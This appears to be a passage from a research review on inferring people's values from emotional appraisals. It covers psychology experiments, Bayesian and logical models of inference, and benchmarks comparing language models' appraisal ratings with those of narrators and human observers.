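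Conte, Brosch and Hahnel (2023), in *Initial evidence for a systematic link between core values and emotional experiences*, examined both centrality and activation in situations involving the environment. The more central people's concern for others and for nature was, the more they felt affiliation emotions, which concern a person's relationship with someone or something else. The same was not true of achievement emotions, which concern a person's own needs and status. But when self-interested values were prominent in a situation, people reported more positive emotions of both kinds. An affiliation emotion would therefore be a poor guide to which set of values lay behind it.

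Another approach is to ask people how often they feel particular emotions in general. Rob Nelissen and colleagues did this in *Emotions and Goals* (2007) and found that how often people felt specific emotions correlated with how they prioritized Schwartz's values. However, frequency depends on what happens to people as well as on how they appraise it. Someone who values achievement may enter more competitions and so have more occasions for pride, even if they appraise each win as anyone else would. Showing everyone the same pictures avoids this problem.

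### Wanting to have the right feelings

Values may also affect which emotions people would *like* to have. Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Desired Emotions Across Cultures*, tested this in eight samples from different regions of the world, with 2,328 people in all. Across the samples, desired emotions matched values:

| People who endorsed | Wanted to feel more |
|---|---|
| Concern for others, such as benevolence | Empathy and compassion |
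| Concern for oneself, such as power | Anger and pride |
| Openness to change, such as self-direction | Interest and excitement |
| Conservation, such as tradition | Calmness (and less fear) |

These patterns did not depend on the emotions people actually experienced. For example, benevolence was linked to wanting compassion, and not just because benevolent people already felt more of it. A preliminary study with 200 people also gave some evidence that values can cause people to want particular emotions.

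This is a problem for every study that relies on people's reports of their own feelings. A person who values nature may want to be upset by a picture of a polluted beach, because they think someone like them should be, and may report more distress than they feel. The researcher would then find the predicted correlation between values and reported emotion even if the picture had affected everyone equally. A similar wish could influence appraisals, since someone who wants to be a caring person has a reason to rate other people's troubles as relevant. The rating would still contain information about their values, but like a questionnaire answer, it would reflect what they think they ought to care about.

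Skin conductance offers a partial check, because people can't easily control how much their fingers sweat. But Conte and colleagues measured it in only one experiment, where it supported the link only for pleasant pictures. The evidence for polluted beaches, where the wish to appear concerned is probably strongest, comes entirely from ratings.

### Personality as a rival explanation

*Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* (Sacchi and Dan-Glauser, 2025) reviews 15 studies of how appraisals relate to five broad personality traits: neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. It leaves out research based on Lazarus's earlier model of stress, which had already received more attention.

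Neuroticism had some of the clearest connections to appraisals. In one study, 500 students imagined two slightly ambiguous social situations, a possible rejection and the preparation of a birthday party. More neurotic students felt more powerless in both, with standardized slopes of .21 for the possible rejection and .11 for the party. They also expected to adjust less well to the consequences of the possible rejection. This fits the view that ratings of coping potential are weak evidence of values.

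Temperament may also affect ratings of norms. Among 118 police officers in Singapore who reported on events in their daily lives, more neurotic officers were more likely to judge an event unfair or a violation of moral standards, and more conscientious officers were less likely to. Other studies in the review found no relationship between these traits and judgments about standards. If the finding for the police is right, a colleague who condemns the nurse might do so partly because she sees most events negatively.

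The review reports mixed results like this throughout. In two studies, more extraverted people had a stronger sense that events served their goals, but two other studies did not find this. Sacchi and Dan-Glauser attribute some of the inconsistency to differences in samples and events, and warn that people may not be fully aware of appraisals that happen almost automatically. They also caution against comparing coefficients across studies. Still, many of the significant standardized associations between traits and appraisals are between about .1 and .4, so personality is at least a serious alternative explanation for the small effects of concern for nature. Conte and colleagues' results held up when they controlled for age and gender, but that does not rule out personality.

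Comparing events that are relevant to a value with events that aren't helps separate the value's effect from a general tendency to see things negatively, which should affect ratings of polluted beaches and dirty rooms alike.

But traits can be selective too. In a study of 120 psychology students, more conscientious students rated words such as "test" and "grade" as more relevant to them and words such as "failure" and "drop-out" as less relevant. A researcher who measured only the value of achievement might have taken the higher ratings for "test" and "grade" as proof that this value affects appraisals.

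Sacchi and Dan-Glauser discuss three ways personality could affect appraisal. People may have different desires, recall different memories easily, or habitually pay attention to different things. Desires are close to what Schwartz means by values, so a researcher who removed all the influence of personality would probably remove some of the influence of values too. The other two differences can lead people with the same values to appraise the same event differently. For example, one of the nurse's colleagues might rate the gift as serious simply because she remembers a patient who was given the wrong tablets years ago.

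### Values and dimensions without a comparable test

The evidence is strongest for goal relevance, on which people's priorities have a small and somewhat inconsistent effect. It is weaker for agency and coping potential, and Conte and colleagues' questions can't separate the two. Their experiments provide even less evidence about goal congruence, because the researchers chose pictures that nearly everyone would find pleasant or unpleasant. They also didn't ask whether the pollution was wrong, so they didn't test norm compatibility, the dimension that should be closest to values.

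Concern for nature is only one value, and it is unusually easy to study because it is easy to photograph and few people openly oppose it. Conte and colleagues expect other values to work the same way but had not tested them. They suggest testing power and achievement next because these lie opposite concern for nature on Schwartz's circle. Pictures that bear on conformity or self-direction would be harder to find, since whether a scene shows obedience or a lack of independence often depends on the viewer.

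The pictures also showed no conflicts between values. A polluted beach is bad for nature and has no obvious benefit to weigh against that, so a strong reaction shows that someone cares about nature but doesn't show what they would give up for it. A photograph of a dam that flooded a valley but supplies a town with electricity would be closer to the nurse's case. Two people who cared equally about the valley might appraise the dam differently if one cared more about the town.

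## Working back from reactions to values in people

Conte and colleagues knew how much their participants cared about nature before showing them a polluted beach. Someone who infers values from appraisals starts with only the reaction and has to work out which values would explain it. This is harder because a prediction about reactions can hold on average but fail for many individuals, and because people with different values often react alike.

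Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the inference requires. For values *V*, an appraisal *A* and an event *e*,

P(*V* | *A*, *e*) ∝ P(*A* | *V*, *e*) × P(*V*).

The left side is the probability that a person holds certain values, given how they appraised the event. P(*A* | *V*, *e*), the likelihood, is how often people with those values would appraise the event that way. P(*V*), the prior, is how probable the values were before anyone saw the appraisal. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1.

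As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half the staff on the nurse's ward put rules first and half put kindness first, and that a colleague calls the gift of tablets a serious violation. If people who put rules first would say this with probability 0.8 and people who put kindness first with probability 0.3, the chance that the colleague puts rules first is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 73%. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, the chance is 52%, barely above the 50% we started with. The small effects in the nature experiments suggest that a single rating is often closer to the second case.

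The conclusion also depends on the prior, meaning how common each value is among the staff. Suppose only one in five puts rules first, and the chance of condemning the nurse is still 0.8 for those who put rules first and 0.3 for those who put kindness first. Then the colleague who condemned the nurse has a 40% chance of putting rules first, so she is still more likely to put kindness first.

More judgments help, but how many an observer needs depends on the likelihoods. A colleague who puts rules first will sometimes be lenient, which counts as evidence that she doesn't put them first. Allowing for this, and assuming that each judgment is independent of the others once her values are fixed, an observer would typically need about six judgments to become 95% sure of her priorities in the first case and nearly 600 in the second.

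A judgment can be weaker evidence of a person's values when her beliefs could also explain it. Suppose half the people who put kindness first expect leftover tablets to cause a fatal mix-up one day, and these people call the gift a serious violation with probability 0.8. The other half do so with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.55. If people who put rules first call it a serious violation with probability 0.8 whatever they expect, the colleague's judgment now gives a 59% chance that she puts rules first. If she also says she isn't worried about mix-ups, the chance returns to 73%, provided that this worry is equally common in both groups.

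### A logic for inferring what someone cares about

Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, propose a way for an artificial agent, such as a household robot, to infer a person's values from the emotions they express. It uses logic instead of probabilities. The model contains agents, states of the world, actions that lead from one state to another, and each agent's beliefs. A value is a simple statement from a finite list *L*, such as "I have coffee", and each person either holds it as a value or doesn't. Joy then has an exact definition:

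joy<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*, *v*) = B<sub>*i*</sub>(*v* ∧ ⟨−*a*⟩¬*v*) ∧ Val<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*).

In words, person *i* feels joy about action *a* with respect to *v* if they believe that *v* is true now and was false before the action, and *v* is one of their values. (The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟨−*a*⟩ refers to the state before the action.) An observer who knows what the joy is about can use the definition to infer both a belief and a value.

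Usually the observer knows which action caused the emotion but not what the person cared about. Luo and colleagues call this an incomplete emotion. They define it by joining the conditions for every statement in *L* with "or", so the person feels joy about the action if at least one condition holds.

In one example, a user drops a cup of coffee and is distressed. The robot can conclude only that the user cares about the cup or the coffee, so it builds an argument for each. In the model, an emotion can concern only one value at a time, so the two arguments conflict and the robot accepts neither. Later the user drops an empty cup and shows no distress. This gives the robot a "blocking" argument, which defeats the argument that the user cares about the cup. The argument for the coffee no longer conflicts with an undefeated argument, so the robot accepts it. Each new observation can add arguments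 and overturn earlier conclusions.

This is the same strategy as comparing someone's ratings across several events, and it shows why the absence of a reaction can be so informative. But the robot concludes too much from that absence. A user who cares about cups may stay calm because this one was already chipped, or may hide their annoyance. Under Bayes' rule, the calm would make it less likely that the user cares about cups, but wouldn't rule it out. The inference also requires the robot to predict what an action usually leads to, and the user to see the consequences the same way.

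The bigger limitation here is that the model doesn't rank values. The nurse's two colleagues both value rules and helping patients, so correct lists of their values would be identical. Luo and colleagues leave preferences among values to future work. They also treat values as similar to goals and desires, which can be as narrow and brief as wanting a coffee, whereas Schwartz's values are broad, lasting priorities. Their paper sets out a method but reports no experiment.

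### Reading a partner's goals

Several experiments have examined how people infer each other's mental states from emotional reactions. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues call this reverse appraisal in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*. In appraisal, an event and a person's mental state together produce an emotion, so an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can work back to the mental state. They tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

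In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against Ethan, an animated character. One version of Ethan showed joy when both players cooperated and regret when he had exploited the participant. The other showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploitation. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second. Both versions used the same strategy and showed the same two expressions, so the difference came from which event each expression followed.

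The second experiment tested whether people were using the expressions as evidence of appraisals. The researchers asked 926 online participants to imagine the first round of a game, and showed them Ethan's reaction as a face, as a typed message, as both or not at all. The joy message was "I like this outcome", and the regret message was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it", which are statements about goal congruence and agency. Participants then rated how likely Ethan was to cooperate next, from 1 to 7.

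| Ethan's reaction | Face only | Message only | Both | No reaction shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy after both cooperated | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Regret after both cooperated | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Joy after exploiting the participant | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Regret after exploiting the participant | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The messages worked about as well as the faces. This suggests that a plain statement of an appraisal can carry much of the information people get from an emotion, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to use appraisal ratings. Joy after exploitation made no difference, perhaps because participants already assumed that someone who had just exploited them was pleased. If so, the joy was weak evidence in the Bayesian sense, because they expected it.

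In two further experiments, participants reported how they thought Ethan had appraised the outcome. Among 145 students playing the game, his expressions affected their next move partly through these perceived appraisals. The appraisal that mattered after mutual cooperation was whether the outcome suited his goals, and when he showed regret for exploiting them, it was whether he blamed himself. The next experiment, with 1,256 people, added anger and sadness and covered all four outcomes of the game. The effect of each emotion on how much cooperation people expected depended on the outcome. A smile raised expectations after mutual cooperation and lowered them after mutual defection. Averaged over the outcomes, the emotions had no significant effect.

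In a fifth experiment, 426 people read typed appraisals instead of seeing faces. Their expectations followed a similar pattern, which supports the claim that perceived appraisals help cause the expectations.

These experiments are about momentary goals, such as whether Ethan wants to cooperate in this game. They also don't show that reverse appraisal gives correct answers. In the first experiment, Ethan's expressions didn't help predict his next move, because both versions of him defected first and then copied the participant's previous choice. People who distrusted the second version drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence.

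Reactions can reveal beliefs as well as desires. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Wu and colleagues (2018) in which observers infer both from a person's face. A smile at an outcome suggests that she wanted it, and wide eyes suggest that she didn't expect it. The nurse's case requires separating beliefs from desires in this way, but a desire for one outcome is still a momentary goal.

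Houlihan and colleagues worked mostly in the other direction. They used a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot, $100,000 in their main example. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Online observers learned what the players had chosen and predicted how strongly each would feel 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief.

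The computer model first infers a player's preferences and beliefs from the choice to split or steal. It then calculates how the player would appraise the result, for example by comparing it with what they expected, and converts those appraisals into emotions. A version with only preferences about money could not explain the observers' predictions. For nearly every emotion, the model also needed preferences about fairness and reputation.

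This shows that people take social preferences into account when they think about emotions, but the inference about preferences starts from an action, not an appraisal. Houlihan and colleagues also compared the model only with what observers predicted, not with what players felt. Even a correct inference would leave open whether a player who split the money generally values fairness or just didn't want to look greedy on television.

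The same paper cites a result that favours starting from appraisals. Given people's ratings of about 6,000 real events on 25 appraisal dimensions, a classifier identified the emotion they had reported, out of 14 options, for 51% of the events. This is far better than chance, but it means appraisals and emotion words are only loosely connected. An observer who sees an emotion has to infer the appraisal and then the values, and can make a mistake at either step. Asking people for their appraisals removes the first inference.

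### From one reaction to a lasting trait

Hareli and Hess (2019), in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions*, argue that observers use a person's emotional reactions to infer stable characteristics of that person as well as facts about the situation. Someone who gets angry at an injustice presumably has values by which the event is unjust and feels able to do something about it. An observer may expect both to be true of that person in other situations.

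They tested part of this in an experiment published in 2010. Participants imagined working in human resources and interviewing a job candidate, who described a failure in a previous job and reported reacting with anger, sadness or no emotion. They then rated the candidate's personality and how the candidate had appraised the failure. Candidates seemed more aggressive when participants thought they had found the situation more urgent, which partly explained the effect of the reported emotion on how aggressive they seemed. Candidates who reported no emotion seemed less warm and gentle, partly because participants assumed that these candidates had found the failure less unpleasant and less of a breach of norms.

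These are lasting traits, but they aren't values. Knowing that someone is aggressive doesn't show whether they would put a rule above a patient. The candidates were also fictional, so there was no true personality to compare with the ratings.

Sometimes the most natural thing to infer from an emotion is a belief. Hareli and Hess describe an older study in which observers judged why a teacher thought a student had failed. The observers inferred that an angry teacher blamed a lack of effort and that a teacher who felt pity blamed a lack of ability.

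An observer's own assumptions can also distort the inference. Mauersberger, Hareli and Hess (2026), in *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, showed people faces that blended anger with sadness. People were equally likely to call a man's face angry or sad when it was 53% angry, but a woman's face had to be 57% angry. In a second study, how dominant a face seemed depended much more on the anger and sadness people saw in it than on the actual mixture. A written appraisal rating avoids the problem of reading faces, but whoever interprets the rating can still apply stereotypes.

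Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, come closer to lasting values. Their model estimates social value orientation, which is how much weight a person gives to their own payoff compared with someone else's. An angle *θ* represents it, and the value of an outcome to the person is

*U* = cos *θ* × own payoff + sin *θ* × other's payoff.

At 0° the person cares only about their own payoff, and at 45° they care equally about their own and the other person's. The angle therefore gives the ratio of the weights they put on the two payoffs, much as the ratio of *w*<sub>help</sub> to *w*<sub>rule</sub> describes how a judge weighs help against rules.

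The model applies Bayes' rule after every round of a prisoner's dilemma. It multiplies the prior for each angle by the probabilities that someone with that angle would make the observed choice and show the observed emotion. Joy after mutual cooperation suggests an angle near 45°, and joy after exploiting the other player suggests one near 0°. Anger at being exploited is much less informative, because the model predicts it from both selfish and cooperative players.

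Terada and colleagues applied this to records of 711 people who each played 20 rounds against a computer-controlled partner with scripted facial expressions. One participant had heard at the start that the partner had a bad reputation, so the model's estimate began near 0°. The partner then played generously and showed cooperative emotions, and the estimate rose to 41° by the last round.

Across all participants, the estimated angle correlated at 0.36 with how they rated the partner's reputation afterwards. The model's prediction of whether the partner would cooperate next correlated at 0.42 with participants' own expectations. Both correlations are moderate, and the researchers suggest that some participants may have paid more attention to actions than to emotions. They also derived the likelihoods from theory without checking how often real people of each type show each emotion. If those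 likelihoods are wrong, the estimated angles will be wrong even if Bayes' rule is applied correctly.

As with Ethan, an inference can agree with participants and still be wrong. When the partner used an exploitative strategy but showed cooperative emotions, the emotions moved the model's estimate towards generosity.

### Checking the inference against people's own answers

A better test would compare inferred values with the values people report. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, did this with stories instead of appraisal ratings. Psychology students in New Zealand wrote stories and completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. A computer then counted how often the stories used words from a dictionary of 1,068 terms, each linked to one of Schwartz's ten values.

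| What students wrote | Students | Average length | Average correlation with the same value in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive experience and a great challenge | 106 | 490 words | 0.07 |
| Seven events central to their lives | 152 | 1,999 words | 0.12 |
| Stories about four ambiguous pictures | 150 | 304 words | 0.01 |

Even the best of these averages is far below the correlations of 0.44 to 0.70 between Schwartz's two questionnaires. The longer life stories did better for some values, with correlations of 0.25 for universalism and stimulation. But the text score for a value often correlated more strongly with the questionnaire score for a different value than with the score for the same value. In the first study, Fischer and colleagues found no clear sign that the text scores distinguished between the values.

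The group averages from the stories and questionnaires matched much more closely. Benevolence came first in both in all three studies, and the overall profiles of the ten values correlated between 0.52 and 0.62. A method can therefore get a group's priorities roughly right while capturing almost nothing of how its members differ.

Counting words is a crude way to find values, which may explain much of the failure. Even when students in an earlier study wrote essays about their values, the dictionary's scores correlated with their questionnaire answers at only 0.16 on average. The assigned topic also affects word choice. Achievement ranked higher in the stories than in the questionnaires, as one would expect from students writing about overcoming a challenge.

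Fischer and colleagues also suggest that stories may reveal which values matter in a particular situation rather than a person's general priorities. Someone may pursue achievement at work and benevolence at home, so a story about an exam would misrepresent their values overall. They add that questionnaires have their own biases, so a low correlation between questionnaires and stories doesn't prove that the stories are wrong.

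People may also disagree about which values a text expresses. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five computer science students to label 50 comments that Dutch citizens had written about local energy policy. The students marked each comment's sentiment, emotions, arguments and topic, and which of 54 values they saw in it. The researchers grouped the values into 20 broader ones. The students agreed barely more than chance about values (a kappa of 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the same was true for emotions.

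The researchers then gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, some of a student's other labels and had it predict which values that student would see in a comment. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. The average score was 0.22 with no information about the student. With labels for the comment itself and nine similar ones, it was 0.23 for sentiment alone, 0.25 for emotions alone and 0.35 for all four kinds of label together. Dobrinoiu and colleagues conclude that combining the labels improved the predictions, but that no single kind did so alone.

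The best result, 0.44, was for a student who already knew more about value theory than the others and may have labelled the comments more systematically. The study had only five students and one small model, so the exact scores mean little. It also measured the values that students saw in other people's comments, which need not be their own.

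## Language models rating how events look to other people

Most studies of appraisal in language models collect third-person ratings. A model reads a person's account of an event and rates how that person appraised it. Researchers then compare the model's ratings with those of the narrators, who know how they saw the event, or of other readers, who have only the text, as the model does.

Suppose the nurse wrote an account of giving away the tablets and rated "the event clashed with my standards" at two out of five. A model that predicted four would be off by two points. Researchers often summarise such errors as a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. A value of 1.5 on a five-point scale means that the model was typically off by about a point and a half, with large errors counting for more than small ones.

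### Early tests

In *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, Zhan, Ong and Li (2023) built CovidET-Appraisals, a dataset based on 241 posts from a Reddit forum about COVID-19. Two linguistics students rated how the narrators appraised their situations on 24 dimensions, giving each dimension a score from 1 to 9 or marking it "not mentioned". On the 40 posts that both students rated, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.497. ChatGPT, the best of six models, reached a correlation of 0.388 with the students' ratings, while four of the others were close to zero.

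The students chose "not mentioned" about 80% of the time for fairness, consistency with social norms, and consistency with the narrator's own values, so Zhan and colleagues left these three dimensions out of their main analysis. These should reveal the most about values, but readers could seldom tell from a post what the narrator thought about them. The narrators never rated their own posts, so ChatGPT's score measures agreement with two students and may be a poor measure of how the narrators saw things.

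In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave three OpenAI models a clinical questionnaire about stress, made up of 18 stories that each unfold in three stages. Half the stories are about a loss, such as a close friend moving away, and half are about a conflict, such as colleagues complaining that you don't do your share of the work. The stories address the reader as "you", as if the events were happening to the model, but the researchers wanted to know whether models perceive stressful situations as people do. They compared the models' answers with those of 100 adults, who thought they had more control over the conflicts than over the losses.

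The models' ratings often changed over the course of a story as people's did. GPT-4, the newest of the three, rated control lower as the stories got worse, as people did. The theory predicts that conflicts will be rated as more controllable than losses, and people rated them that way, but GPT-4 did not. All three models also rated control lower than people did. Yongsatianchot and colleagues suggest that people know from experience how to deal with a critical colleague, and that a model may not be able to infer those options from a few sentences. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the importance of staying calm the highest possible rating in every story, which the researchers suspect came from fine-tuning on human feedback.

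### How closely GPT-4 matches human readers

Better models soon came much closer to human readers. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used 200 short stories that psychologists had written to suggest 20 different emotions. GPT-4 rated how the main character would appraise each event. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.945 for pleasantness, 0.887 for whether the character had caused the event, and 0.758 for whether a person or some outside force had caused it. A second study used accounts that both their writers and other readers had rated. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the readers' than to the writers', so it rated events much as an average observer would.

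The 200 stories were deliberately clear, but real accounts are often vague. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, therefore used 1,200 of the real events collected by Troiano and colleagues, each rated by its writer and five readers on 21 dimensions. To check reliability, they first had GPT-4 rate 108 of the events five times. The ratings from different runs correlated at 0.87 on average, and at 0.93 for whether the event clashed with the writer's standards. This shows only that GPT-4 gives similar answers to an identical prompt, whereas people who answered Schwartz's portraits twice did so weeks apart, when their views could have changed.

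GPT-4's error against the writers' own ratings was 1.45 on the five-point scale, slightly lower than the 1.57 of individual human readers. Its error was lower on all 21 dimensions. But when Ruder and colleagues took the most common of five ratings, people did better, with an error of 0.99 against 1.12 for GPT-4. Combining ratings should help people more, because different readers make different mistakes, while five runs of one model tend to repeat the same ones.

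Pooling reduced GPT-4's error more than the variation between its runs seems to explain. The published error fell from an average of 1.61 for five individual runs to 1.12 when they were pooled. In the reliability check, however, GPT-4's runs typically differed from each other by only 0.61 points. If those differences were random noise, removing all of it would reduce the error only to about 1.55. The comparison between individual ratings is therefore probably safer.

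A model could also match readers' ratings without representing how appraisals and emotions are related. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, examined this with 432 versions of the prisoner's dilemma, set in a game show, a business deal and a romance. They varied what the two characters chose, whether the main character found the outcome fair, and whom that character held responsible. OpenAI's o3-mini and three small open models then chose the character's most likely emotion from a list of six. The models' answers matched the predictions of appraisal theory between 52% and 58% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The study had no human raters, and the theory links being betrayed to anger, disappointment and regret, so some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable.

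Fairness had a strong effect on the models' answers, but responsibility had very little. Someone who cooperates and is let down should be angriest when they blame the other person, but the models' ratings of anger did not show this. Yeo and Jaidka also gave the models 150 prompts that named the character's emotion and asked for the appraisals behind it. Llama 3.1's ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between emotions. The other models' ratings did, but not reliably in the way the theory predicts. All four models associated happier emotions with outcomes that met the character's goals.

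### Stories with a narrator and five observers

The most thorough of these tests is *CAREBench*, for which 1,000 people in Britain and the United States described a recent emotional event by answering a chatbot's questions. The chatbot assembled their answers into a story, which they could correct. The narrators then explained in their own words why the event mattered, whether they had expected it, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control and who was responsible. They also rated 22 statements, such as "I am responsible for this situation". For 500 of the stories, five other people read the text and answered the same questions from the narrator's point of view.

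Six models did the same task. The table gives their average error in normalised units, where 0 would be a perfect match with the narrators.

| Rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| PsyLLM, a small model fine-tuned on synthetic counselling conversations | 0.349 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 |
| Human observers | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.430 |
| EmoLLaMA 13B, fine-tuned on emotion data | 0.443 |

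Three models therefore did slightly better than the typical human observer. The explanations were harder to score. Evaluators judged 57% of Claude's explanations consistent with the narrator's, compared with 45% of the human observers'. But when they had to choose the single best explanation, they chose the human observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. The evaluators often disagreed with each other, so these differences are uncertain.

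Giving the models a narrator's own explanation along with the story made their ratings more accurate. But when a model first wrote its own explanation, its ratings usually got worse. Claude's error rose by 0.017 and GPT-5.2's by 0.011, although Llama's fell by 0.033. The researchers noticed that the models tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have distorted their ratings.

A further experiment swapped one person's explanation for another's. For each dimension, the researchers selected stories that the narrator and an observer had rated on opposite sides of the midpoint. In one story, a fan watches his basketball team lose. If he had felt powerless and an observer had assumed otherwise, the model would rate the story once with each person's explanation, and the researchers would check whether its ratings changed in the same direction as the two people's.

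For Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the changes correlated moderately to strongly with the differences between people on most dimensions. The correlations were weaker for Llama and PsyLLM, and close to zero for EmoLLaMA. PsyLLM made the smallest errors of all but responded less to the swaps than Qwen, which was less accurate than the human observers. Low error is therefore weak evidence that a model's ratings depend on the reasons people give.

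The swaps also suggest that these ratings are weak evidence of a model's values. The model's ratings changed with the interpretation in the prompt, even though the event and, presumably, any values the model has stayed the same. A model that responds strongly to the swaps is doing the task well, but its ratings mostly reflect the interpretation it was given.

### Matching the average but not the disagreement

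Five observers of one story often disagree, and their disagreements may partly reflect what each cares about. *CAREBench* tested whether models could reproduce this variety. It had the four open models rate each story repeatedly, with settings that made their answers vary, and compared the spread of their ratings with the spread among people.

The models' ratings varied, but the variation only weakly matched human disagreement. The researchers ranked the 22 statements by how much the ratings varied, once for people and once for each model. Qwen's ranking correlated with the human one at only 0.20, and the other three models' correlations were below 0.1. The statement on which Qwen's ratings varied most was also the one that divided people most in 5.4% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random pick. Adding the observers' explanations raised Qwen's correlation to 0.27, but adding descriptions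 of their background and personality made little difference.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, had reached a similar conclusion with three older collections, including CovidET-Appraisals. On the 1,200 events that Ruder's team used, a baseline that gave the majority rating missed people's average by 1.275 points and the variance of their ratings by 0.883. Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of the general-purpose models, reduced the error on the average by a third but the error on the variance by only a sixth. Personal descriptions of the raters improved the estimates of a smaller Qwen model but made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting the average. Zhou and colleagues point out that their collections had only two to eight raters for each text, which makes the true amount of disagreement hard to estimate.

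This failure limits what the ratings can be used for. If the nurse's two colleagues each wrote an account of hearing about the gift, the useful information would be how their appraisals differed. A model that gave both of them an average colleague's reaction could have a fairly low error and still miss the difference in their values.

### Relevance, agency, norms and coping compared

The next table shows the errors by dimension. The figures for GPT-4 and for readers of the same events come from the study by Ruder and colleagues and are in points on a five-point scale. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the observers come from *CAREBench* and are in normalised units, so GPT-4 can be compared only with the readers, and Claude only with the observers.

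| What raters had to judge | GPT-4 / readers | Claude / observers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | 1.54 / 1.63 | 0.182 / 0.217 |
| Agency: the narrator's responsibility | 1.34 / 1.45 | 0.323 / 0.389 |
| Agency: other people's responsibility | 1.51 / 1.60 | 0.393 / 0.402 |
| Coping: the narrator's control | 1.44 / 1.56 | 0.353 / 0.409 |
| Coping: living with the consequences | 1.65 / 1.84 | No such item |
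| Norms: the narrator's own standards | 1.45 / 1.57 | No such item |
| Norms: laws and social norms | 1.08 / 1.31 | No such item |

Claude's low error for relevance may not show much skill, because nearly all the narrators had chosen an event that mattered to them, so a high rating was a safe guess. On the harder question of whether the event related to the narrator's goals and plans, Claude's error was 0.500, worse than the observers' 0.442. This is discouraging because that question comes closer to showing which concern is at stake.

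Several models had trouble judging agency. GPT-5.2 was better than human observers at judging the narrator's responsibility but worse at judging other people's (0.451 against 0.402) and at judging whether someone had caused the situation on purpose (0.431 against 0.405). The researchers consider responsibility, control and certainty the models' weakest areas. Coping is hard for people to judge too. In the older collection, readers made their largest errors on whether writers thought they could live with the consequences, which depends on facts about a person's life that a short text rarely includes.

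The low error for social norms may be as misleading as the one for relevance. *Appraisal Trajectories in Narratives Reveal Distinct Patterns of Emotion Evocation* (Schäfer, Wagner and Klinger, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on events from the same collection. The model's error for social norms was 1.11, the lowest of the 21 dimensions. Yet it gave a high rating to only about half of the events that the writers had rated four or five, meaning clear violations. If most events break no rule, a model can achieve a low average error by giving low ratings nearly everywhere, even if it misses many of the violations.

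Few of these collections measure norm compatibility. Troiano and colleagues' events come with two suitable questions, one about the writer's own standards and one about laws and social norms. CovidET-Appraisals has a similar pair, but its annotators could rarely answer them. CAREBench has neither question. Its nearest items are "This situation is fair and deserved" and "This situation concerns who I am and what I stand for", and the second could apply equally to someone who had kept their principles and someone who had betrayed them. The stress questionnaire has questions about blame, and Yeo and Jaidka ask about fairness and responsibility. The newest and largest models have therefore been tested least on norm compatibility, the dimension closest to values.

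### Why accuracy is not evidence of a model's own values

Even perfect accuracy on norms would show only that a model can attribute values to other people, which it can do without giving those values any weight itself. Accuracy also makes the model's own values harder to infer. If two models with opposite priorities both matched every narrator's ratings exactly, their ratings would be identical and would reflect only the narrators' values.

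A model can also rate events from an outlook that a researcher describes to it. When Yongsatianchot and colleagues told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer as a person with depression, the models gave the same stories lower ratings for controllability and higher ratings for self-blame, as the theory predicts for depressed people. These ratings reflect the outlook the models were given, not their own. The same is true in the tests with narrators, where the story supplies the outlook.

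### Could the errors be more revealing?

A model's errors in rating how events look to other people might reveal more about its values than its accurate ratings do. Readers have to fill in what a text leaves out, and they may use their own standards to do it. If a model read hundreds of accounts of rule-breaking and consistently overestimated how troubled the narrators were by what they had done, it might put more weight on rules than the narrators do. A researcher could look for such a pattern by subtracting each narrator's rating from the model's and examining the differences.

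The published errors can't show whether there is a pattern of this kind, because squaring a miss removes its direction. A model that always rates one point too high has the same error as one that is too high half the time and too low the other half. The two parts of the error are related by

error² = (average gap)² + variance of the gaps.

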